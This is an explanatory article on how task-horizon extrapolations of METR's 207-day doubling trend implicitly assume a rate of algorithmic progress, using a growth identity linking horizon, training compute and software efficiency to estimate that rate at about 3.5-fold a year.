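# Algorithmic progress inside task-horizon forecasts of AGI

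## Time horizons, compute and algorithmic progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. One way to forecast its arrival is horizon extrapolation, which uses the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it run commands, use tools and work through many steps. Forecasters plot task length against each model's release date, draw a line through the points, and extend it until it reaches a length that they take to mark AGI or the full automation of some job, such as programming.

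Task-horizon forecasts extend a single trend line that has several causes. AI developers have trained successive models with more computing power, and their researchers have found better ways to design and train models, so that a given amount of computing power yields more capability. Plotting task horizons against time combines these causes. Anyone who extends the line assumes that their combined effect will continue at the past rate, without having to state how much each contributes. A horizon forecast therefore contains some assumption about how fast software will improve, even when its author never mentions software. Identifying that assumption requires understanding what produces the trend and how to define software improvement as a quantity.

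### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the capabilities of AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that the organisation updates as it tests new models.

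Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that take eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs much faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. A program can score every task.

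The researchers then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at the level of human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

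p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

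With natural logarithms, the odds of success simplify to (h/t)^β. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 has odds of 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks, a success rate of 67%. Its odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on half-hour tasks and 1 to 4 (20%) on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

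A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on an earlier estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

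The formula also assumes that difficulty for the AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption by fitting a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. On this evidence, a tenfold gain in horizon within that flat range represents much less improvement than the next tenfold gain. Equal distances on METR's chart may therefore not represent equal amounts of progress.

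### The 207-day trend and the one-month extrapolation

Having a horizon for each model, Kwa and colleagues plotted the leading models against their release dates. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is an increase of 3,300 times, or nearly twelve doublings. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

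log H = a + b × (release date)

The slope b gives a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, which is the same within the margin of error. Release date is the equation's only explanatory variable, so there are no separate terms for the computing power that went into a model or the quality of the methods.

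Kwa and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling their data 10,000 times, first over families of related tasks, then individual tasks, then runs. It reflects how much the slope might have differed with other tasks and other attempts, but not the chance that progress speeds up or slows down. They thought the trend might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025, since o3 was well above the trend line.

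The slope of the trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, which raises the line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

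A different set of tasks can change the slope much more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspected that the human time estimates explained the difference, since these describe an engineer who already knows the code and may understate how long an outside contractor needs for the easier tasks. The 207-day doubling time therefore applies to METR's suite and METR's kind of worker, and a forecaster who uses it for AGI assumes that it carries over.

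The best-known forecast of this kind comes from extending the line. Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or about six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, these would take 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, ending in late 2028. Since o3 lay above the fitted line, the line itself crosses the threshold later than that.

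Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take about an hour, and that eight-hour tasks amount to valuable software projects. A one-month horizon matters because, if the results carry over to real work, AI systems could then automate many software tasks that now take a person a month. This claim covers only software and is much weaker than a claim of AGI. They called their extrapolation naive and cautioned that the tasks may not represent real work and that the trend may change.

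The forecast date depends on how the threshold is defined, and the doubling time determines how much a stricter definition delays it. If a forecaster requires 80% reliability, horizons are four to six times shorter, so the AI needs another 2 to 2.6 doublings and reaches the threshold 13 to 18 months later. The choice of human worker has a larger effect. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths resemble the contractors' times, since the people it hires start without context. If the threshold were instead a task that takes maintainers a month, the AI would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 1.3 to 2.4 years at the same pace. If every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would shift by 1.9 years. Because growth is exponential, such forecasts are fairly insensitive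 to errors in today's horizon and more sensitive to the growth rate.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the method on a shorter timescale. In January 2026 she predicted the longest horizon at the end of that year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. The estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left few failures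 from which to estimate an upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded more cautiously that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact. With an interval that wide, an artefact is hard to rule out from this one model.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports a new round of METR evaluations with added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

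### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of calculations a developer's computers perform to train a model. It grows when the developer uses more or better chips, or runs them for longer. It excludes experiment compute, which the developer uses to try out ideas beforehand.

Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is improvement in methods that achieves the same capability with less training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 units of compute and it scores 70% on a test. A year later, with a better design and training procedure, the developer reaches the same score with 1 unit. The new methods need a third of the compute, so the algorithmic multiplier A has risen from 1 to 3.

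Instead of using less compute, the developer can train a new model with the full 3 units and the better methods. The result should be about as capable as a model trained with 9 units in the old way, so its effective compute, A × C, is 9 units. If the developer also quadruples its training compute to 12 units, effective compute reaches 36 units. That is a twelvefold increase over the year, with a factor of 4 from more compute and a factor of 3 from better methods.

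The multiplier, A, is harder to measure than compute. Anyone with the records of a training run can count its calculations, but A can only be measured by comparison, and the result depends on the test that defines "the same capability". A new method might cut the compute needed for a given mathematics score by two thirds but save almost none on a test of general knowledge. The multiplier also depends on which improvements are included. METR tests each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. It chooses and adjusts this scaffold for each model. A better scaffold can lengthen a model's horizon without further training, which counts as software progress under a broad definition but not under one limited to training methods.

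The horizon data do not separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in late 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. The researchers attribute the longer horizons to gains in reliability, reasoning and tool use, which could have come from more compute, better methods or both.

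Trends in horizon, compute and software must be in the same form to be compared, but writers variously give a yearly factor F, a growth rate g or a doubling time T in years. These are related by g = ln F and T = (ln 2)/g ≈ 0.693/g. In the table, the compute and software figures come from the invented example above, and only the horizon trend is measured.

| Quantity | Yearly factor F | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time T |
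|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic multiplier A (example) | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Training compute C (example) | 4 | 1.39 | 6 months |
| Effective compute A × C (example) | 12 | 2.48 | 3.3 months |
| 50% time horizon, as measured by Kwa and colleagues | 3.4 | 1.22 | 6.8 months |

Growth rates are convenient because they add when two quantities multiply. The rates of 1.10 for software and 1.39 for training compute add to 2.48 for effective compute, up to rounding. Doubling times do not combine so simply, as 7.6 and 6 months give 3.3. If the developer's methods stopped improving but its training compute still quadrupled each year, effective compute would grow at 1.39 instead of 2.48, and its doubling time would lengthen from 3.3 months to 6. How much the time horizon's growth would slow depends on how many doublings of effective compute it takes to double the horizon, which cannot be determined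 from a trend line of horizon against release date.

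## What a straight line against the calendar assumes

### The growth identity

Finding out what keeps METR's line straight requires an equation with terms for compute and methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the assumption that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The only condition is that it be smooth enough to differentiate. Write X for effective compute, A × C, and g_H, g_C and g_A for the yearly growth rates of the horizon, training compute and the algorithmic multiplier. When X changes a little, H changes by the slope of F times the change in X:

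dH/dt = F′(X) × dX/dt

Since X is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C:

dX/dt = X × (g_C + g_A)

Putting the second line into the first and dividing both sides by H gives

g_H = [X × F′(X) / F(X)] × (g_C + g_A)

The quantity in square brackets is the elasticity γ, the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. So

g_H = γ × (g_C + g_A)

This is the third equation of Whitfill and colleagues' paper, in slightly different notation. In the earlier invented example, with fourfold compute growth and threefold software growth a year, g_C + g_A is 2.48. With γ at 0.49, the horizon grows at 1.22 a year, which matches the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured. At that elasticity, developers have to increase effective compute about fourfold to double the horizon.

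If H = F(A × C), the rest follows by algebra. The result holds at each moment, and γ may change as effective compute grows.

### What has to stay constant

Extending METR's line assumes that H keeps growing at 1.22 a year, and therefore that γ × (g_C + g_A) stays at 1.22, though the individual terms can change. Suppose that from 2028 developers can only double their training compute each year instead of quadrupling it. The line still holds if methods then improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, because effective compute grows twelvefold either way. It also holds if methods keep improving threefold a year while γ rises from 0.49 to 0.68.

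The total can also change while compute growth does not. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 even though compute costs did not rise faster than before. If so, the identity implies that either γ or the growth of A went up.

The software improvements of 2019 to 2025 helped to produce the slope, so extending it does not ignore algorithmic progress. A forecaster who ignored software would set g_A to zero and attribute all of the growth to compute, which requires a γ of 0.88. If compute growth then fell from fourfold to twofold a year, that forecaster would expect the doubling time to lengthen from 207 days to 414. With software still improving threefold a year and γ at 0.49, it would lengthen to only 287 days. Both forecasts would be 414 days if software growth slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and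 colleagues assume. Adding threefold yearly software progress on top of the 207-day trend would count software twice, shortening the doubling time to about 144 days without any new reason to expect faster progress.

Implicit algorithmic progress is the rate of software progress that a forecast needs in order to hold but does not state. Rearranging the identity gives it:

implicit g_A = g_H / γ − g_C

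For past years, the formula estimates how fast software improved, and Whitfill and colleagues use it that way. For future years, it gives the rate at which software must improve to keep the horizon on the line. That rate depends on what the forecaster expects of compute and γ, so two people can draw the same line while assuming different rates of software progress. With γ at 0.49, someone who expects compute to keep quadrupling each year must assume software improves threefold a year, while someone who expects compute to double must assume sixfold.

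### Two worlds with the same trend line

The slope of the trend is a single number, but it depends on γ, g_C and g_A, so many combinations of the three fit equally well. For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every 207 days, software could be improving threefold a year. It could also be improving ninefold a year, with a given gain in effective compute lengthening the horizon by less.

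| | 3× world | 9× world |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growth per year | 4× | 4× |
| Software, growth per year | 3× | 9× |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 12× | 36× |
| Elasticity γ | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Horizon doubling time | 207 days | 207 days |
| Doubling time if software stops improving | 371 days | 535 days |
| Doubling time if compute stops growing | 468 days | 338 days |

Forecasters in the two worlds would have the same chart and publish the same date for a one-month horizon. If software stopped improving, their forecasts would be wrong by different amounts. A one-month horizon is about six and a half doublings beyond o3's, so at 371 days per doubling in one world and 535 in the other, the two worlds would reach it nearly three years apart. If compute stopped growing instead, the 3× world would slow down more.

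More years of data on the same line would measure the 207-day doubling time more precisely, but they would not show whether γ is 0.49 with software improving threefold a year or 0.34 with software improving ninefold. The line could even stay straight while γ drifted down from 0.49 to 0.34, if software progress sped up from threefold to ninefold over the same period. The slope does rule out any γ above 0.88 if compute grows fourfold a year and methods do not get worse. Any smaller positive γ fits if software improves fast enough.

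Plotting horizon against training compute instead of the date does not solve the problem either. Compute has grown and methods have improved over the same years, so a plot of successive leading models would have a slope of 0.88 in both worlds. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's total research compute and its models' horizons from 2018 to 2025 and found that the two grew at nearly the same rate. This does not show that horizon is proportional to compute, because methods also improved over those seven years. Separating the two effects requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families of models and estimated γ at about 0.45, which is closer to the value in the 3× world.

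### Whether compute and algorithms multiply

The form F(A × C) is a strong assumption. It means that a threefold improvement in methods has exactly the same effect as tripling the compute, for small and large models alike. It also means that developers can replace one with the other without limit, so with methods a thousand times better, they could match today's best model on a thousandth of the compute.

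Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the gain from a better method is the same at every scale. They trained small language models of two designs, the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, a standard design before it. They compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so no single multiplier describes it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a low standard of prediction and 29 times less at a higher one. Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers.

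They also found that improvements overlap. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM at small scale, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains would give 21.7. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation, and they warn that it is sensitive to the exponent they estimated for the LSTM. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 does not depend on that extrapolation.

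If the multiplier grows with compute, some of what looks like software progress happens because developers bought more chips. Let a 1% rise in compute raise the multiplier by δ%, and let n be the growth that comes from new methods alone. The identity becomes

g_H = γ × [(1 + δ) × g_C + n]

A steady trend is still possible, but "software stops improving" now has two meanings. Suppose half of software's growth rate in the 3× world came from larger scale. If researchers found no new methods but compute kept growing, the doubling time would lengthen to 266 days instead of 371. If compute stopped growing but researchers kept finding new methods, it would lengthen to 936 days instead of 468.

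The measured rate of software progress also depends on the method that researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider ever larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Forecasters need the gain over today's methods, which a historical rate measured against an old baseline can overstate.

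*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures software progress in two ways, as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability for a given amount of compute. Under the identity, each measure can be converted into the other. A threefold improvement cuts the compute needed for a given horizon to a third, or lengthens the horizon at the same compute by a factor of 3^γ, which is about 1.7 when γ is 0.49. If the multiplier varies with scale, the two measures may disagree because they compare at different amounts of compute.

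### Whether the elasticity is stable

The elasticity is the same at every level of effective compute only if F is a power law:

H = k × (A × C)^γ

where k is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues argue for this from the trends themselves. Horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. If software growth is proportional to compute growth, γ must have been steady too. The argument depends on that proportionality, which they assume. Without it, a falling γ and accelerating software would fit the same trends.

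They also tested the relationship between horizon and compute on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the developer used much the same methods and varied the compute. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line with a common slope. That slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Adjusting for models that had too little training data for their size raised the figure to 95%.

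A curve in which γ falls as compute grows did slightly better, at 97%. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Only Llama was run on METR's own tasks, and those runs were done less carefully than METR's usual ones. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. If γ does fall with scale, effective compute has to grow faster and faster to keep the horizon on its line. A fall from 0.49 to 0.34 would raise the required growth from 12-fold to 36-fold a year.

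*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple theoretical reason, taken from earlier work, to expect a power law. Suppose an agent fails each step of a task independently with probability ε. Its horizon, the longest task it completes half the time, is then about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, so the horizon should rise as a power of compute.

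The mechanism explains the shape better than the size. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard estimate of how training compute reduces prediction error, and calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much compute. This gives a γ of only 0.15. To keep the horizon doubling every 207 days with compute growing fourfold, software would have to improve about 700-fold a year, which is not credible. The likely weak points are the assumptions that one mistake ruins a task and that errors on steps match errors in predicting text. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at recovering from mistakes.

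A power law also cannot hold all the way to AGI if AGI means a system that can do every task human experts can do, however long. Kwa and colleagues point out that such a system would have an infinite horizon. A power law gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of effective compute.

### Inference compute, scaffolds and data

C measures only the calculations in training, so anything else that lengthens the horizon is included in A, even if it isn't an algorithm.

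Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, is one example. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use more of it than earlier models because they reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, at a substantially higher cost per use. The identity counts this as a tenfold software gain. But developers pay for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so they can raise inference only until the model costs too much to be useful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates that kind of increase from the extra compute an agent uses on larger tasks, and argues that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable inference scaling. Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing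 returns so far when agents on METR's tasks use more inference compute. They add that researchers have not yet defined a joint scaling law for training and inference, so there is no standard way to give inference its own term.

Results also depend on the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, compared 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that changing the scaffold in some cases cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100.

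On GAIA, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, which a multiplier A that applies equally to every model cannot represent. This analysis is a first pass that an AI model carried out under the researchers' guidance, and the size of the effects depends on which scaffold they chose as a baseline. METR's original study limited the problem by running most models in one basic scaffold, but it used a different one for o1 and its preview version, which had trouble using tools. Some of o1's measured gain may therefore come from the scaffold.

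Training data may be the largest source of what is called algorithmic progress. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to using that term for all progress not explained by compute, because much of it comes from better data. He sees signs that new algorithms have begun to matter more, but their effects are still hard to separate from those of data. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure, started to work partly because earlier data had made models good enough to succeed sometimes.

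Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small experiments from September 2026 that compared the gains from better model designs with those from better training text. The design changed from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the text from a 2019 collection of web pages to far larger and better filtered collections from 2025. Data contributed more, although the researchers call it naive to conclude that most progress between 2019 and 2024 was just data engineering. Gundlach and colleagues cite contrary evidence that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* even suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

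The mix of sources behind software progress matters for a horizon extrapolation because some may run out before others. Developers might run short of good data or reach the limit of what customers will pay for inference while researchers are still finding better training methods. The extrapolation implicitly requires a certain rate of software progress from all of these combined, so evidence about training methods alone is not enough to tell whether developers will achieve it.

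### What METR expects if compute slows

In an appendix on what could change the trend, Kwa and colleagues write that the compute behind the most impressive language models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and that training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months. That range alone leaves the software rate quite uncertain. With γ at 0.49, the 207-day trend implies threefold software progress a year if compute doubles every 6 months, and 5.2-fold if it doubles every 10.

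They are unsure whether developers can expand training or inference compute by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expect limits on compute to slow horizon growth somewhat. Because better methods can substitute for compute, they expect the slowdown to be "partially compensated" by more investment in algorithms. They do not estimate the size of either effect.

Suppose compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year in the 3× world. By the identity, the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 207 days to 287 if software growth stays at threefold a year. If the extra investment raises software growth to fourfold, the compensation is partial and the doubling time lengthens to 247 days. Full compensation would take sixfold software growth. In the 9× world, the same drop in compute growth lengthens the doubling time to only 257 days without a software response, but full compensation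 would take 18-fold software growth.

METR's researchers expect limits on compute, taken alone, to bend the line downward. They think training models to act as agents and using AI to automate AI research are more likely to steepen it. Extending the 207-day trend assumes that these opposing influences roughly cancel out.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post about METR's metric, advises against extending the lines much past one work-month. By then AI will probably be automating significant parts of AI research, and bottlenecks might slow compute growth around 2030.

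## Estimating the software progress hidden in the trend

Solving the growth identity for software progress requires the growth rate of the horizon, the growth rate of training compute, and the elasticity γ. METR's trend provides the first, and the research institute Epoch AI's estimates of leading models' training compute provide the second. Nobody publishes γ, so Whitfill and colleagues measured it themselves. Their paper mainly forecasts how horizons will grow if compute growth slows. The software rate appears in an appendix, where they call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate. This estimate is still the most direct one available because it is based on time horizons instead of test scores or prediction errors.

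### The Llama and Qwen experiment

Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to measure γ. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 in several sizes from half a billion upward. The researchers judge that the developers made little use of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Heavy distillation would make the small models better than their own training compute could explain.

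The researchers converted benchmark scores into horizons with a method that METR's Thomas Kwa had published. Together with the Llama runs on METR's own tasks, this gave 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. They left the smallest Qwen model out of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because even the next size up scored close to random guessing. Then they fitted

log H = c + γ log C

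with a single γ for all 30 points and a separate constant c for each family and benchmark, which absorbs the differences in method between Llama and Qwen.

The line fitted the points well, but the longest horizons were lower than it predicted. Whitfill and colleagues suggest one cause is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so its larger models had more parameters but no more data. Developers of the models on METR's chart have probably increased parameters and data together.

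To correct for this, the researchers used a published formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters and training data. For each model, they calculated the predicted error and the least compute that could reach it with the best balance of parameters and data. Refitting the line to these adjusted amounts improved the fit and gave a γ of about 0.454. At that value, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

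### Software progress of about 3.5-fold a year

Whitfill and colleagues then took the models on METR's chart for which Epoch AI has compute estimates, leaving out Chinese ones, and solved the identity for software growth. The answer was 1.265 a year, which means that methods improved about 3.5-fold annually. They report only this result, but METR's 207-day trend makes it possible to recover the compute growth that goes with it:

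1.222 / 0.454 = 2.69 (effective compute, about 15-fold a year)

2.69 − 1.265 = 1.43 (training compute, about 4.2-fold a year)

The second figure is credible, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Software accounts for 1.265 / 2.69, or 47%, of the growth in effective compute. The elasticity multiplies both the software and compute terms, so software also accounts for 47% of the growth in the horizon.

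Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses nearly the same share, 46%, to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power. He multiplies horizon growth by this share to estimate the growth that software alone would produce. But he applies the share to the faster horizon trend since 2023, which is valid only if software and compute sped up in the same proportion.

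The 95% interval for the software rate runs from 0.667 to 3.614 a year, or 1.9-fold to 37-fold annual growth. If the 207-day trend and the 4.2-fold compute growth are both right, the low end implies a γ of 0.58 and the high end a γ of 0.24. Software would then account for 32% of the growth in horizons at the low end and 72% at the high end, with compute accounting for the rest. If compute stopped growing and software kept its pace, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen to 650 days at the low end and 289 days at the high end.

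The interval extends much further upward than downward because γ is in the denominator. Raising γ by 0.1 lowers the software rate from 3.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, while lowering it by 0.1 raises the rate to 7.6-fold. Errors in compute growth matter less. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Using that figure lowers the software rate to about threefold a year.

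The interval also leaves out some sources of error:

- The 30 points come from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues caution that γ may differ for other models. The models that set METR's trend are mostly closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- The longest horizons still fell slightly short of the line after the adjustment. If γ is already lower for the largest models, an average over the whole range understates software progress. A γ of 0.35 for those models would imply nearly eightfold progress a year.
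- Developers disclose little about the compute they use after the main training run. If that compute has grown faster than the estimates record, the calculation counts the difference as software, and 3.5-fold is too high.

### Pre-training and everything after it

Whitfill and colleagues note that their figure closely matches an older one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given standard of text prediction fell about threefold a year.

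The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 2024 analysis assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, the first author of the horizon paper, has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. In Epoch AI's review of the literature, Anson Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. With updated data, the 95% interval for the threefold figure is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

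Another difference is that the 2024 figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, while time horizons also reflect post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. If pre-training methods alone improved threefold a year, a total improvement of 3.5-fold would leave very little for post-training, even though reasoning models arrived within the period of METR's trend.

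*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives another measure of pre-training progress. The training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper notes that a fuller account would include what models can do after pre-training.

There is too little public data on post-training to estimate a trend. Anthropic has informally put the gain at threefold a year, without explaining the figure. Combined with threefold progress in pre-training, that would give ninefold a year in total. Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, though he says the guess could change from one day to the next.

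Several estimates near threefold a year can therefore agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists an Epoch AI estimate that training compute requirements halve every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models. The last estimate concerns the cost of running a model, which could fall slowly even while training methods improved quickly.

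### Why a similar method gives sixfold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies nearly the same procedure to a broader measure of ability. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and fitted a slope, k, between capability and the logarithm of training compute. Three generations of Llama, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. After the researchers used this slope to remove the effect of compute, the scores of leading models still rose by 0.297 points a year. Achieving that rise with compute alone would require multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

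The result depends heavily on which model family is used. The first Llama generation implies fivefold progress, Llama 2 fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, because its k is only 0.12. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

This matters for the horizon estimate because half of that experiment uses Llama 3.1. The Rosetta Stone paper includes a conversion from its scale to METR's, in which one capability point multiplies the horizon by e^3.69. Multiplying k by 3.69 gives a rough γ of 0.66 for the first Llama, 0.74 for Llama 2 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1, the last of which is close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found. The average of the three is 0.62. With that value, software would need to improve only 1.7-fold a year to produce METR's trend. These values are approximate because the conversion is a fitted line with an R² of 0.85,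 but they suggest that the older generations would have given a much lower software rate.

Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold software progress a year in one paper, while a similar γ implies 3.5-fold in the other, because the trend in the first paper is faster. There, leading models gained 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, which converts to a horizon that doubles about every four months instead of every seven. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year and a γ of 0.44, software must improve more than twentyfold a year to explain that trend.

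The sixfold figure describes the most capable models at each date. When the researchers instead followed models of any size with the best methods for their compute, they got a ninefold figure. The most capable model often comes from a developer that spent heavily, and its methods may not be the most efficient. A horizon trend follows the most capable models, so the sixfold figure is the closer comparison.

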